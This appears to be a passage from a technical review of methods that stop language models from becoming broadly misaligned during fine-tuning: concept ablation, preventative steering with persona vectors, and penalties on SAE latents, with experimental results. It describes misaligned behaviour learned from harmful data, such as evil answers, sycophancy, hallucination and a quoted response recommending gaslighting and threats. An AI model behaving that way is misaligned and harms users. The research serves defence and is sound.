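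The loss of seven to nine points on insecure code fits the objection. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' experiments with their own variant of CAFT, which uses unlabelled directions, fit it less well. On bad medical advice, ablation during training raised the model's adherence to the intended style from 2.28 to 2.85 out of 5. On a financial-advice dataset they had skewed towards right-leaning posts, it raised the score for financial content from 0.77 to 0.87. The task scores give no evidence that the projection deleted anything useful in either case.

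The variant suppressed the unwanted behaviour less. The table compares the variant with Nadaf's experiment and with ablating the same directions in a model after ordinary fine-tuning. The political row shows how much the probability of a right-leaning answer rose on questions unrelated to finance.

| Unwanted behaviour | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ablation during training | Ablation of the finished model |
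|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, Qwen2.5-14B (Nadaf) | 27.7% | 0.0% | 36% fewer than without ablation |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B (Gilligan-Lee and colleagues) | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Rightward drift, Qwen2.5-1.5B (Gilligan-Lee and colleagues) | +0.137 | +0.123 | +0.080 |

In Nadaf's experiment, ablation worked far better during training than afterwards. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports an even sharper contrast in small models that learned to write vulnerable code from examples labelled "do not use". Setting four SAE latents to zero in the finished model left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%, while setting them to zero during fine-tuning brought it to 0%. This is weak evidence, because Enkhbayar describes the training run only briefly, expands CAFT as "Circuit Ablation Fine-Tuning" instead of "Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning", and reports no run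 with random latents.

The 1.5B results show the opposite. Damage to the model explains part of the medical advice result, since ablating the finished model made it refuse 65 of 800 general questions and cut its adherence score to 1.18. Damage doesn't explain the political result, because the content scores were nearly equal. Perhaps the directions captured only part of the unwanted tendency, and the model had time to learn the rest by other means while training under the projection. This is a guess, but the half-strength copy would lead us to expect it.

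Nadaf's result is the most striking of the three. His model gave no misaligned answers on any of 83 groups of questions, and its coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3. However, his random control is weaker than it looks, because it matches the persona subspace in the number of directions but not in how much of the activation they carry. Four random directions out of 5,120 carry very little, so removing them disturbs the model less than removing four that carry a lot. Nadaf acknowledges that he didn't run a control matched on the amount of activation carried.

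The choice of direction can matter more than the decision to ablate. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that ablating the persona direction of a model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from about 21% to about 10%. Ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%, and ablating a direction from a different harmful dataset didn't remove the behaviour either. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), ablating a direction from an insecure-code version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct increased misalignment in a version trained on bad medical advice, while ablating the medical model's own direction reduced it. A developer who reuses one "misalignment direction" across datasets could therefore increase misalignment.

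CAFT also needs access to the weights and separate engineering for each model. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that researchers had tested each existing remedy for emergent misalignment on at most two models, none larger than 32 billion parameters.

### Earlier attempts to erase concepts

Researchers were removing concepts from representations well before CAFT, often to stop a text classifier from using an author's gender or race. In null-space projection, they train a linear probe to predict the concept from the representation, project out the direction the probe uses, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. Amnesic probing uses the same projection as a causal test. If the classifier gets worse at its main task afterward, researchers conclude it had been using the concept.

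Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for a concept can rely partly on features of the main task, even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly. If the task and the concept are correlated on the hardest examples, using both kinds of features separates the groups by a wider margin, and training favours a wide margin. The direction that the researcher projects out to remove the concept then contains task features as well.

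The two-cue example shows how a mixed direction would affect CAFT. Write the activation as (c, s), so that the correct direction to ablate is (0, 1), and suppose the developer ablates (0.6, 0.8) instead. This leaves only the combination 0.8c − 0.6s, which equals 0.2 times the label on every training example. To fit the labels from this small remainder, training gives c a weight of 4 and s a weight of −3. Once the ablation is removed, the model still gets the training examples right, because 4 − 3 = 1. But it relies heavily on s, the cue the developer was trying to exclude, and predicts −3s when c is absent.

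Kumar and colleagues found similar damage in practice. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers didn't use it and a sound erasure method should have left their accuracy unchanged. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words. Whenever task and concept were correlated in the data used for erasure, repeated projection reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance. It also reduced the accuracy of two tweet classifiers to below 60%.

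Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, changing the concept in the text already shifted the predicted probability by about 25% when accuracy began to fall. By that point, the classifier depended on the concept more than it had before the erasure.

Adversarial removal, which trains the classifier alongside a probe and changes the classifier's representation to defeat it, worked little better. On the negation task it reduced the classifier's reliance on the concept but did not eliminate it, and on the synthetic task it made the classifier rely on the concept when ordinary training had not. Kumar and colleagues also proved that a probe can have the same accuracy on a representation free of the concept as on one that still depends on it, so a probe's failure to find the concept is poor evidence that the concept has been erased.

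These proofs assume a frozen representation and a trained probe, so they don't apply directly to CAFT, which retrains the network around the projection and usually finds its directions by other means. The objection to amnesic probing still applies, though. Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers lost accuracy under projection although they had never used the concept, so amnesic probing would have led to the false conclusion that they had. Similarly, if blocking V during training prevents misalignment, this doesn't show that the model would have learned misalignment through the concept V is named after. V may also carry something the model needs to learn the harmful task at all, and in Nadaf's experiment that task did disappear along with the misalignment.

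Kumar and colleagues recommend testing the method where the concept plays no part, to confirm that nothing changes. Nadaf ran a similar check by fine-tuning on benign data under the same projection, and the model learned the benign task fully. He doesn't count this as independent evidence, because he again measured task learning by alignment scores. A stronger check would use a task with a score that doesn't depend on alignment, such as arithmetic or translation.

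## How does preventative steering work, and how well?

Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait's direction to the model's activations during training, whereas concept ablation blocks that direction. Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025, together with the persona vectors it uses.

### Building a persona vector

A persona vector is a trait direction made by subtracting one average activation from another. The developer writes system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that encourage or discourage the trait, then asks the model the same questions under both kinds to collect responses for the two averages. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen and colleagues' recipe, uses five versions of each instruction and 20 questions chosen to bring out the trait. Another language model judges the responses, and the researchers keep only those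 that score at least 50 out of 100 on both the intended trait and coherence.

The developer then runs the model on the remaining responses and averages its activations over the response tokens, leaving out the prompt. At each layer ℓ, the persona vector is

v_ℓ = (mean of h_ℓ over trait responses) − (mean of h_ℓ over contrasting responses)

Making these vectors takes no training, so researchers can produce many of them with little compute. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a similar pipeline for 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic".

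The contrasting responses show the opposite trait only in some cases. For their "evil" vector, Grant and colleagues contrast "You are an evil assistant", followed by more specific instructions, with the neutral "You are a helpful assistant". For sycophancy, they add an instruction to behave in the opposite way. In both cases, the two sets of responses differ in wording and subject matter as well as in character, and the vector can reflect any of these differences. Nadaf's method avoids this problem by using identical text for both speakers.

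The recipe fails if the model refuses to produce responses that show the trait. Grant and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,000 "evil" responses, and the judge rated none of them evil. Nearly all were refusals, so the resulting direction separated refusing from answering, and adding it during fine-tuning gave no protection. The researchers got a usable vector by recording Qwen3-4B's activations on evil responses that a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had written. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also transferred a vector from a related fine-tuned model to recover a direction that the standard recipe had missed.

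### Adding the vector during fine-tuning

During fine-tuning, the model replaces the activation at one layer with

h′ = h + εv

at every token position. The vector stays fixed, and ε sets its strength. Grant and colleagues keep v at its original length, so ε = 1 adds the average gap between evil and neutral responses, and ε = 2, their main setting, adds twice that. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they add it after the 20th of the model's 28 blocks (its layers) and train low-rank adapters throughout the model. The finished model runs without the vector.

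The usual explanation for why this works is that training compensates for the added vector. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes the vector as forcing training to shift the weights away from the trait, which cancels the pressure from the harmful data.

As a simplified example with one variable, let x be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, measured in multiples of v. Suppose the model fits the training data best when the total amount is 3. The original model has x = 0.

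- Ordinary fine-tuning raises x to 3.
- With ε = 2, the vector supplies 2 of the 3, so training raises x only to 1. The finished model has 1.
- With ε = 5, the vector supplies too much, so training lowers x to −2. The finished model shows less of the trait than the original did.
- If earlier training has already raised x to 3, adding ε = 2 makes the total 5. Training then lowers x to 1.

The final value is 3 − ε whatever the starting point. A vector at right angles to v would not affect x, because training would compensate along that vector's direction instead.

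A rival explanation is that the model learns the trait in full but treats the vector as a cue for expressing it, so the trait disappears when the developer removes the vector. Only the adapters in the last eight blocks could learn this rule, because the earlier blocks never receive the vector.

Both explanations predict good behaviour once the vector is removed, but their other predictions differ. If the vector is an arbitrary cue, a random vector should work just as well. A cue should also do little to a model that already has the trait, because that model fits the data without learning anything new. The model should attach harmless habits in the training data to the cue along with the harmful ones, whereas compensation for an evil vector should not affect harmless habits.

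### Tests on "evil" data

Grant and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their main dataset has 4,681 examples, each with a mild and a strong response to the same user question. In one example, the user asks for psychological techniques to help someone become more open to different perspectives. The mild response suggests exploiting the person's emotional vulnerabilities, while the strong one recommends gaslighting, isolation and threats.

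After three epochs of training, each model gave ten answers to each of 20 held-out questions designed to bring out the trait. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, scored each model's 200 responses for evil from 0 to 100.

| Training data | No defence | Preventative steering, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong "evil" responses | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| Mild "evil" responses | 34.3 | 1.3 |

The original model scores 0 for evil. The model that averages 33.3 gives answers whose scores vary widely. 30% of its responses scored 50 or more, and its answers to one question included scores of 0 and 90.

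On the strong data, increasing the strength ε from 1 to 9 lowered the evil score from 63.3 to 2.8. At ε = 2, the score was 33.9 when the loss was computed only on the responses, almost the same as when it was computed on the whole conversation.

The choice of judge probably doesn't explain these results. The researchers checked 5,005 significant differences between conditions, and none reversed significantly when Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, rescored 192,000 responses. The absolute scores do depend on the judge, and GPT-4.1-mini was the most lenient of the four compared. The published error bars cover variation between responses but not between training runs, so small differences between conditions may not be reliable.

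The dataset favours the method because the vector and the training data come from the same model playing much the same role. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the dataset's harmful responses under prompts asking it to be evil, and the researchers obtained the responses for the vector in the same way. A developer with harmful data from elsewhere couldn't count on this similarity.

### Is any vector enough?

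To test the arbitrary-cue explanation, Grant and colleagues repeated the training on the strong data with a random vector and with a sycophancy vector, both rescaled to the length of the evil vector. The models kept 98% of the evil score they would have had without a defence when trained with the random vector, and 95% with the sycophancy vector. The random vector raised the loss on the training data about as much as the evil vector did, so it wasn't simply too weak to affect the model.

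The experiments on a trait the model already had are stronger evidence for compensation. The researchers first trained a model on the strong data without a defence, which brought its evil score to 91.7, and then trained it again on the same data. Without the vector, the score after retraining was 91.4. With the vector, it was 8.9 points lower than this at ε = 0.5, 61.0 points lower at ε = 2 and 88.4 points lower at ε = 9, even though every training example was still evil.

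At every strength they tested on both the original model and the already evil one, the reduction in the evil model was within 2.8 points of what the same strength had prevented in the original. The final score depended on ε and hardly at all on the starting point, as in the one-number model. If the vector were only a cue, it would be unclear why training on evil data made an already evil model behave better once the vector was removed.

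These results rule out that any vector of the right length would work, but they don't rule out every version of the cue explanation. The evil vector already makes evil text more likely, so training may link evil behaviour to it more easily than to a random vector. The scores also depend partly on the evaluation system prompt, which suggests that some of what the model learns is tied to its context. Compensation and cue learning could both contribute to the results.

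The controls also provide little evidence about whether the protection depends on evil in particular, because a random direction and sycophancy are both far from evil. A vector for a closer trait, such as rudeness or recklessness, would be a harder test.

### What else the model fails to learn

A selective defence should block the trait and let the model learn everything else. To test this, Grant and colleagues put every response in the strong dataset into capital letters, so that the model could learn a harmless habit along with the harmful one. They then measured how much of the trained model's text was in capitals.

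On the held-out questions used to choose the settings, the model wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals without a defence and 50.8% with the evil vector at ε = 2. The figures in the table are slightly different because they come from the main set of evaluation questions.

| Strength ε | Evil score | Letters in capitals | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 93.2 | 98.5% | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% | 79.8 |
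| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% | 79.1 |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% | 78.7 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% | 82.6 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% | 86.8 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% | 90.5 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% | 89.3 |

On this model, preventative steering is selective only when it is weak. At ε = 1, it removes about a third of the evil score while barely reducing the capitals habit. At ε = 1.5, it halves the evil score, and the model still learns most of the habit. At higher values, the two fall together, and every setting that nearly eliminates evil also nearly eliminates the capitals.

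Coherence scores rise with strength over this range, because a model that has learned little from the data still writes like the original model. The scores therefore don't show the problem. Extreme strengths do break the model. At ε = 100, its output was a meaningless string of programming terms.

Simple compensation doesn't explain the lost capitals. The responses used to compute the evil vector were in ordinary type, so the vector adds no push toward capitals for training to offset. The vector may still act partly as a cue, so that the model ties everything it learns, including harmless habits, to the vector's presence. Or a strong vector may disturb the later layers so much that training mainly corrects the disturbance. Training on the capitals data with a random vector of the same length would help separate these explanations. If the model still learned the capitals, general disturbance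 would be the less likely cause.

### Other traits and models

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more traits on Qwen2.5-7B and with the evil trait on three other models. Where they could, they chose the steering strength based on how much of a harmless habit the model still learned, so the settings differ. The table gives the score for each trait.

| Trait and model | Strength ε | Original model | No defence | With the trait's vector |
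|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Answering in Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1.2 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Writing in capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Optimism, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Evil, Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.0 | 90.4 | 42.2 |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.2 | 92.6 | 62.5 |
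| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 0.0 | 90.9 | 55.8 |

The method works best on style. It completely blocked pirate speech, Spanish and capitals, and it could block one style while the model learned another. When the training responses were in Spanish and in capitals, the capitals vector at ε = 1 reduced the capitals score to 0.3, but the model still learned Spanish almost fully. A style may be easier to capture in a single direction than a trait such as evil, which can take many forms.

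Optimism fell below the original model's level, as the one-number model predicts when the vector adds more of the trait than the training data require. Too high a steering strength could therefore remove part of a trait that the model was supposed to keep.

The apparent failure on Llama-3.1-8B is partly a consequence of the setting. On the capitals version of the data, ε = 6 reduced Llama's evil score from 93.4 to 49.1 while the model still wrote 96.8% of its letters in capitals, a better trade-off than any setting achieved on Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-4B did similarly well, as its evil score fell from 91.1 to 42.0 and it wrote 98.5% of its letters in capitals. On the ordinary data, raising the strength to 9 reduced Llama's evil score to 23.1, but coherence fell to 78.6, compared with 90.6 without a defence. No strength tested came close to eliminating the trait on Llama without damage.

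Preventative steering failed more clearly on hallucination, the habit of making up facts. Even at ε = 9, the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0, and on Qwen3-4B at ε = 3 it fell only from 99.2 to 98.5. The vector also failed to reduce hallucination in a model that had already learned it.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* independently found the same weakness. At a strength of 3, hallucination remained at 77.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, 94.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and 70.0% on Qwen2.5-14B. The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Adding it during fine-tuning cut compliance from 72.3% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% on Llama. Most of the change came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where hallucination was still above 96%.

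Part of the explanation may be that training on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and the vector offset that damage. The vector may also represent a general willingness to answer, since one of the instructions used to build it was to make up a plausible answer instead of admitting ignorance. Compensating for the vector would then make the model decline more often. This is a guess, but it shows how a vector named after one trait could act mainly on another.

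The change happened to make these models safer, but that isn't guaranteed. With the sycophancy vector, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, though this small difference between single training runs may be noise. Coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs. A developer who checked only these usual measures would have missed the change in refusals.

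### Using one trait's vector against another

Grant and colleagues found that the evil vector also suppressed sycophancy, but the sycophancy vector had little effect on evil. The sycophancy vector at ε = 5 left the evil score at 81.4, compared with 91.7 without a defence. The evil vector at the same ε reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, about as much as the sycophancy vector did at ε = 1.5. The two vectors have similar lengths, so a difference in steering strength doesn't explain the asymmetry, which had been predicted from gradient measurements made before training.

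Sycophancy may have fallen because the evil vector contains something that sycophancy also involves, such as a general departure from the model's usual character. But at strengths of 3 and above, the vector also stopped Qwen2.5-7B from learning capitals, which have nothing to do with character. Some of the fall in sycophancy may therefore reflect a broader failure to learn from the data. The sycophancy result can't distinguish between these explanations because the experiment had no harmless habit for comparison.

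### Emergent misalignment and reinforcement learning

In all these tests, the training data openly showed the unwanted trait. Emergent misalignment is a harder case because the data don't show the broad trait. Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering with an evil vector on four such datasets, one of insecure code and three of bad legal, medical and security advice. They judged it excellent at preventing broad misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, and the models stayed coherent.

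However, the method also reduced the narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach. Whether this is a drawback depends on the developer's purpose. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may be glad to block bad medical advice, but the vector didn't separate the broad character from the narrow task. Nadaf's projection had the same problem.

Kaczér and colleagues also found that adding an evil vector during reinforcement learning could stop the model from learning the task at all. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and training rewards the good ones. The vector changes these responses, so training probably has little to reinforce because a model steered towards evil may rarely produce a response that earns a reward. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model producing good responses, because it supplies the correct ones.

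## What happens when causally tested features are penalised during training?

Developers who use concept ablation or preventative steering mostly choose a direction based on what it seems to represent. BLOCK-EM (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) instead selects SAE latents by testing whether steering them changes a finished model's behaviour. It then fine-tunes the original model with a penalty on moving those latents in the harmful direction.

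### Choosing the latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalise 20 latents together, and results from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who developed the selection method, suggest why one may not be enough. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make its answers less accurate, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Each bad-advice dataset also produced its own mix of misbehaviour, and no mix matched the effect of any single latent.

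Their search needs two models, the original and a copy that has already become misaligned, which they make by training for one epoch on bad financial advice. They run both on Wang and colleagues' 44 evaluation prompts, which tend to draw out misaligned answers. An SAE describes the activations at layer 20 with about 131,000 latents. For each latent, the researchers compute the activation shift:

Δ_k = (average activity of latent k in the misaligned model) − (average activity in the original)

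They keep the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.

They then test each of the 500 latents by steering. They test whether a latent can induce misalignment by pushing the original model's activations the way fine-tuning moved that latent and measuring the rise in misaligned answers. They test whether it can repair misalignment by pushing the misaligned model's activations the opposite way and measuring the fall. A latent's score is the sum of the two changes, and they keep about 40 rising and 40 falling latents.

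A push of a given size may have little effect along one latent but make the model incoherent along another. The researchers therefore try a range of strengths for each remaining latent and compare the latents, each at the highest strength that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent. Without this limit, a latent that made the model produce gibberish would appear to be very effective at fixing misalignment, because the judge doesn't classify gibberish as misaligned.

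Ranking latents by the sum of the two changes can favour ones that induce misalignment but don't repair it. A latent that induces 30 points of misalignment and repairs none would outrank one that induces 10 and repairs 15. For their main set of 20 latents, Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoided this by requiring each latent to both induce and repair some misalignment, then ranking by repair alone. This requirement is weak because any change above zero passes, and with 44 prompts a change in one answer could be enough.

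Requiring a latent to both induce and repair misalignment is still informative, because one effect doesn't imply the other. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the latents that induced the most misalignment did not consistently repair it across models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice.

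Conversely, some latents can repair a misaligned model but do little to induce misalignment in the original. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) found many of these among the latents whose activation fell most when GPT-4o learned to give bad advice. Restoring one of the latents, which is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and incoherence also stayed below 1%. A latent of this kind seems to protect against misalignment, so a developer would have good reason to preserve it during training, but a strict two-sided test could discard it.

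### A penalty that works in one direction

During fine-tuning, the developer runs a frozen copy of the original model on the same text and compares the latents in the two models. Let z_k be the activity of latent k at one token in the model being trained, and b_k its activity at the same token in the frozen copy. K⁺ contains the selected latents that rose in the misaligned model, and K⁻ contains those that fell. The penalty at that token is

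P = Σ_{k in K⁺} max(0, z_k − b_k)² + Σ_{k in K⁻} max(0, b_k − z_k)²

The developer averages P over the tokens of the training responses and adds it to the ordinary loss with weight λ.

Suppose a latent in K⁺ has an activity of 1 in the frozen copy. If training raises it to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25 and its gradient pushes the activity back down. If training lowers it to 0.6, the difference is negative, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. For a latent in K⁻, decreases are penalised instead of increases. Because SAE activities can't be negative, a latent in K⁻ can incur a penalty only at tokens where it was active in the frozen copy.

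BLOCK-EM's penalty is less restrictive than CAFT's projection because it lets a latent remain as active as it was in the original model on the same text, so training can still use whatever the latent already contributed. The penalty also permits a small rise above that level. If raising a latent by e lowered the ordinary loss by 100e, training would minimise −100e + λe², which is lowest at e = 50/λ. The latent could rise by 0.05 with a λ of 1,000, and by 0.0005 with a λ of 100,000.

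### Results after one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained low-rank adapters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. Two larger open models rated the answers to 29 held-out prompts for severity on a scale of 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as misaligned. As in the tests of CAFT, the model was meant to learn the narrow bad behaviour but behave well otherwise.

The original model gave no misaligned answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 40%. With λ = 1,000, the rate was 21%, incoherence barely changed, and the model gave about as much bad financial advice as before. With λ = 100,000, the rate was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent, which here includes absurd and off-topic answers.

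Much of this damage seems to involve the later layers. The gradient of the penalty reaches only the weights up to layer 20, while layers 21 to 32 train on the ordinary loss alone and can adapt to the constrained activations. When the researchers froze those 12 layers, the penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%. The model still learned the task, and incoherence stayed near its unpenalised level even at λ = 50,000. Freezing alone does not explain the reduction in misalignment, because the frozen model without a penalty was almost as misaligned as the fully trained one.

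Penalising the latents found with financial data also reduced misalignment from other data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the same 20 latents while training separate models on bad health, legal, career, educational and car advice and on vulnerable code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average across the six domains. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by 4.14% relative to training without the penalty. Latents found with health data also reduced misalignment from financial data.

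This is better transfer than *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found for single directions. A set of 20 latents can cover more than a single direction can. The datasets are also more alike than their subjects suggest, because they all derive from Wang and colleagues' work. Wang and colleagues attribute the similar levels of misalignment across their advice datasets to the data being generated the same way. The results are therefore weak evidence about transfer to harmful data from an unrelated source.

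The 29 held-out prompts are also close to the 44 used for selection, since both sets come from the same two research projects, though no prompt appears in both. At high λ, the penalty worked better on the selection prompts than on the held-out ones, so the choice of latents seems to be fitted to the selection prompts to some extent.

The researchers repeated the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, finding new latents for each, and again saw large reductions. They also report a better balance of safety and task performance than four other defences. A set of 42 latents pooled from several searches did better still on Llama-3.1-8B and increased performance on the narrow tasks. However, the paper gives this increase as 40.37% in one place and 24.65% in another for the same λ, so its size is uncertain.

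### Controls on the choice of latents

Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment. This control is weaker than it sounds, because most SAE latents hardly respond to fine-tuning and the one-sided penalty has no effect on a latent that doesn't shift. Vetter and colleagues found that only 7% to 27% of the latents in their models shifted. If the same holds here, about one to five of the 20 random latents would have shifted.

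A better comparison skips the steering tests and penalises the 20 latents with the largest activation shifts. Fine-tuning changes these latents the most, so the penalty has large shifts to suppress. Penalising them reduced misalignment only partly and worked much less well than the full procedure. This is the best evidence that the steering tests provide information that the size of the shift does not. Ranking latents by induction alone during the steering screen also worked poorly, so the repair test seems to contribute too.

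Vetter and colleagues independently found that the size of a latent's shift did not predict how well it could steer the model. Among the 200 latents with the largest shifts, they also compared those whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment with 50 chosen at random. They recorded the highest misalignment rate each latent could induce within the 10% limit on incoherence. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, this rate averaged between 2.2% and 4.6% for the latents chosen by description, and 0.2% or less for the random ones. Only about a fifth of all the candidates induced misalignment, so most of the latents chosen by description had no effect.

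Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran several other variations:

- **Shuffled signs.** They kept the same 20 latents but randomly reassigned them between K⁺ and K⁻, which made the protection much weaker. A latent that fine-tuning raises incurs no penalty if it is in K⁻, so this result mainly confirms that the penalty has to oppose the movement that training causes.
- **One set at a time.** Penalising only K⁺ or only K⁻ worked less well than penalising both. This fits OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning on bad advice both strengthens harmful latents and weakens protective ones.
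- **Fewer latents.** Misalignment dropped sharply when the number of penalised latents reached about 13. The three latents added between 10 and 13 did little when penalised alone, so the drop seems to depend on covering enough latents together.
- **The final layer.** The researchers repeated the search at layer 32 and applied the penalty there, with much weaker results. They conclude that the mechanism is easier to control at intermediate layers. The SAE for layer 32 came from the version of Llama without instruction training, however, and a poor match between the SAE and the model may explain part of the difference.

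### From steering to learning

The steering tests improve on choosing a direction by its label because they show that the selected latents can affect misalignment, both in the original model and in the one that fine-tuning has made misaligned.

It is less clear how much these latents contributed to the misalignment from fine-tuning. The steering screen shifts the original model's activations by 0.7 times their typical length, or about 10 units. Ustaomeroglu and Qu treated some latents with an average shift of only 0.042 as especially promising. The two figures are on different scales, and the average includes many tokens at which a latent is inactive, but the steering shift is probably much larger than any change fine-tuning makes to one latent. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, steering Gemma 3 27B with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" latent made 62% of its answers misaligned,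 while fine-tuning on bad advice made at most 35% misaligned.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, distinguish latents that could cause a response from latents that did cause it. To find the second kind, they estimate how much less likely a particular response would become if a latent returned to its average level. For a latent with direction d, the estimate at one token is

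δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the response. The estimate is large only if the latent is unusually active and the response is sensitive to it. The researchers compared misaligned and aligned responses to the same prompts and selected the 100 latents with the largest differences in δ. This set contained more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 latents with the largest activation shifts did. BLOCK-EM starts from the activation shift, so it may miss some of the latents that matter most.

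Dupre la Tour and Mossing's estimate also concerns a finished model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the penalty stayed near zero during training, so the selected latents stayed close to their limits on the training responses. The trained model also gave fewer misaligned answers to held-out prompts. The claim that holding down the latents prevented the model from learning misalignment is an inference from that reduction. The comparison with latents chosen by shift alone makes this claim more plausible, but the penalty may have restrained other features too.

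One reason is that steering and the penalty act along somewhat different directions. An SAE's encoder weights compute a latent from an activation, and its decoder weights map the latent back. Steering adds the latent's decoder direction, while the penalty's gradient follows its encoder direction, which may overlap with features that nobody tested.

Other evidence about training makes it plausible that the latents play a role in misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model's misalignment score was still zero. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) offers a gradient-based explanation in which training on narrow data also strengthens harmful features with nearby directions. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by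 34.5%, more than removing examples at random. These findings are consistent with misalignment developing through the harmful latents. However, it can evidently develop without strengthening the 20 latents that BLOCK-EM penalises, since it returned in longer training while the penalty stayed near zero.

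## What does preventative steering do to the training signal?

A penalty on SAE latents changes the loss function, so its effect on the gradient follows from the formula. Preventative steering adds a vector to the activations without changing the loss function, so its effect on the gradient depends on how the rest of the model responds. The one-number model of compensation predicts this effect, and Grant and colleagues measured it.

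### A gradient for the one-number model

Let b be the amount of the trait that the weights supply and ε the amount that the vector supplies, in units chosen so that the model fits the training data best when the total is 1. A simple loss with this property is

L = ½(b + ε − 1)²

The training signal on b is the negative gradient, 1 − b − ε. It strengthens the trait when positive and weakens it when negative. Training ends when the signal reaches zero, at b = 1 − ε. The table shows what happens to a model that starts with b = 0.

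| Strength ε | Starting loss | Starting signal | b after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The signal changes sign at ε = 1, where the starting loss is lowest. Above that, the vector supplies more of the trait than is needed to fit the data, so the starting loss rises with ε and training drives b below zero. Between 1 and 2, training does this even though the starting loss is still lower than it would be without the vector.

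If earlier training has raised b to 1, adding the vector creates a signal of −ε, and training again ends at b = 1 − ε. This is why steering can also remove a trait the model already has.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general model for prompts and noted that it could also cover edits to activations. In their model, training moves the trait from the level the prompt elicits to the level that fits the data, and a fraction k of that change remains when the developer removes the prompt. Setting k = 1 gives the one-number model. If k = 0, everything the language model learned is tied to the prompt, which is the extreme case of the cue explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and found that k was close to 1 across 32 combinations of trait, training data and prompt, and slightly lower where the effects were large.

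If we apply their formula to steering, a model without the trait ends at k(1 − ε) and a model that already has it ends at 1 − kε. The difference is 1 − k at every steering strength. Grant and colleagues found almost no difference between the two models on evil data, which suggests that k is near 1 for that trait.

The results for capital letters suggest a lower value of k. The evil vector supplies no capitals, so a model that fully learned to use them under steering should keep a fraction k of the habit afterwards. At ε = 2, the habit fell to about 59% of its level without a defence. No single k fits both results, so the one-number model describes the evil trait better than it describes the other things learned from the same data.

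### Measuring the signal

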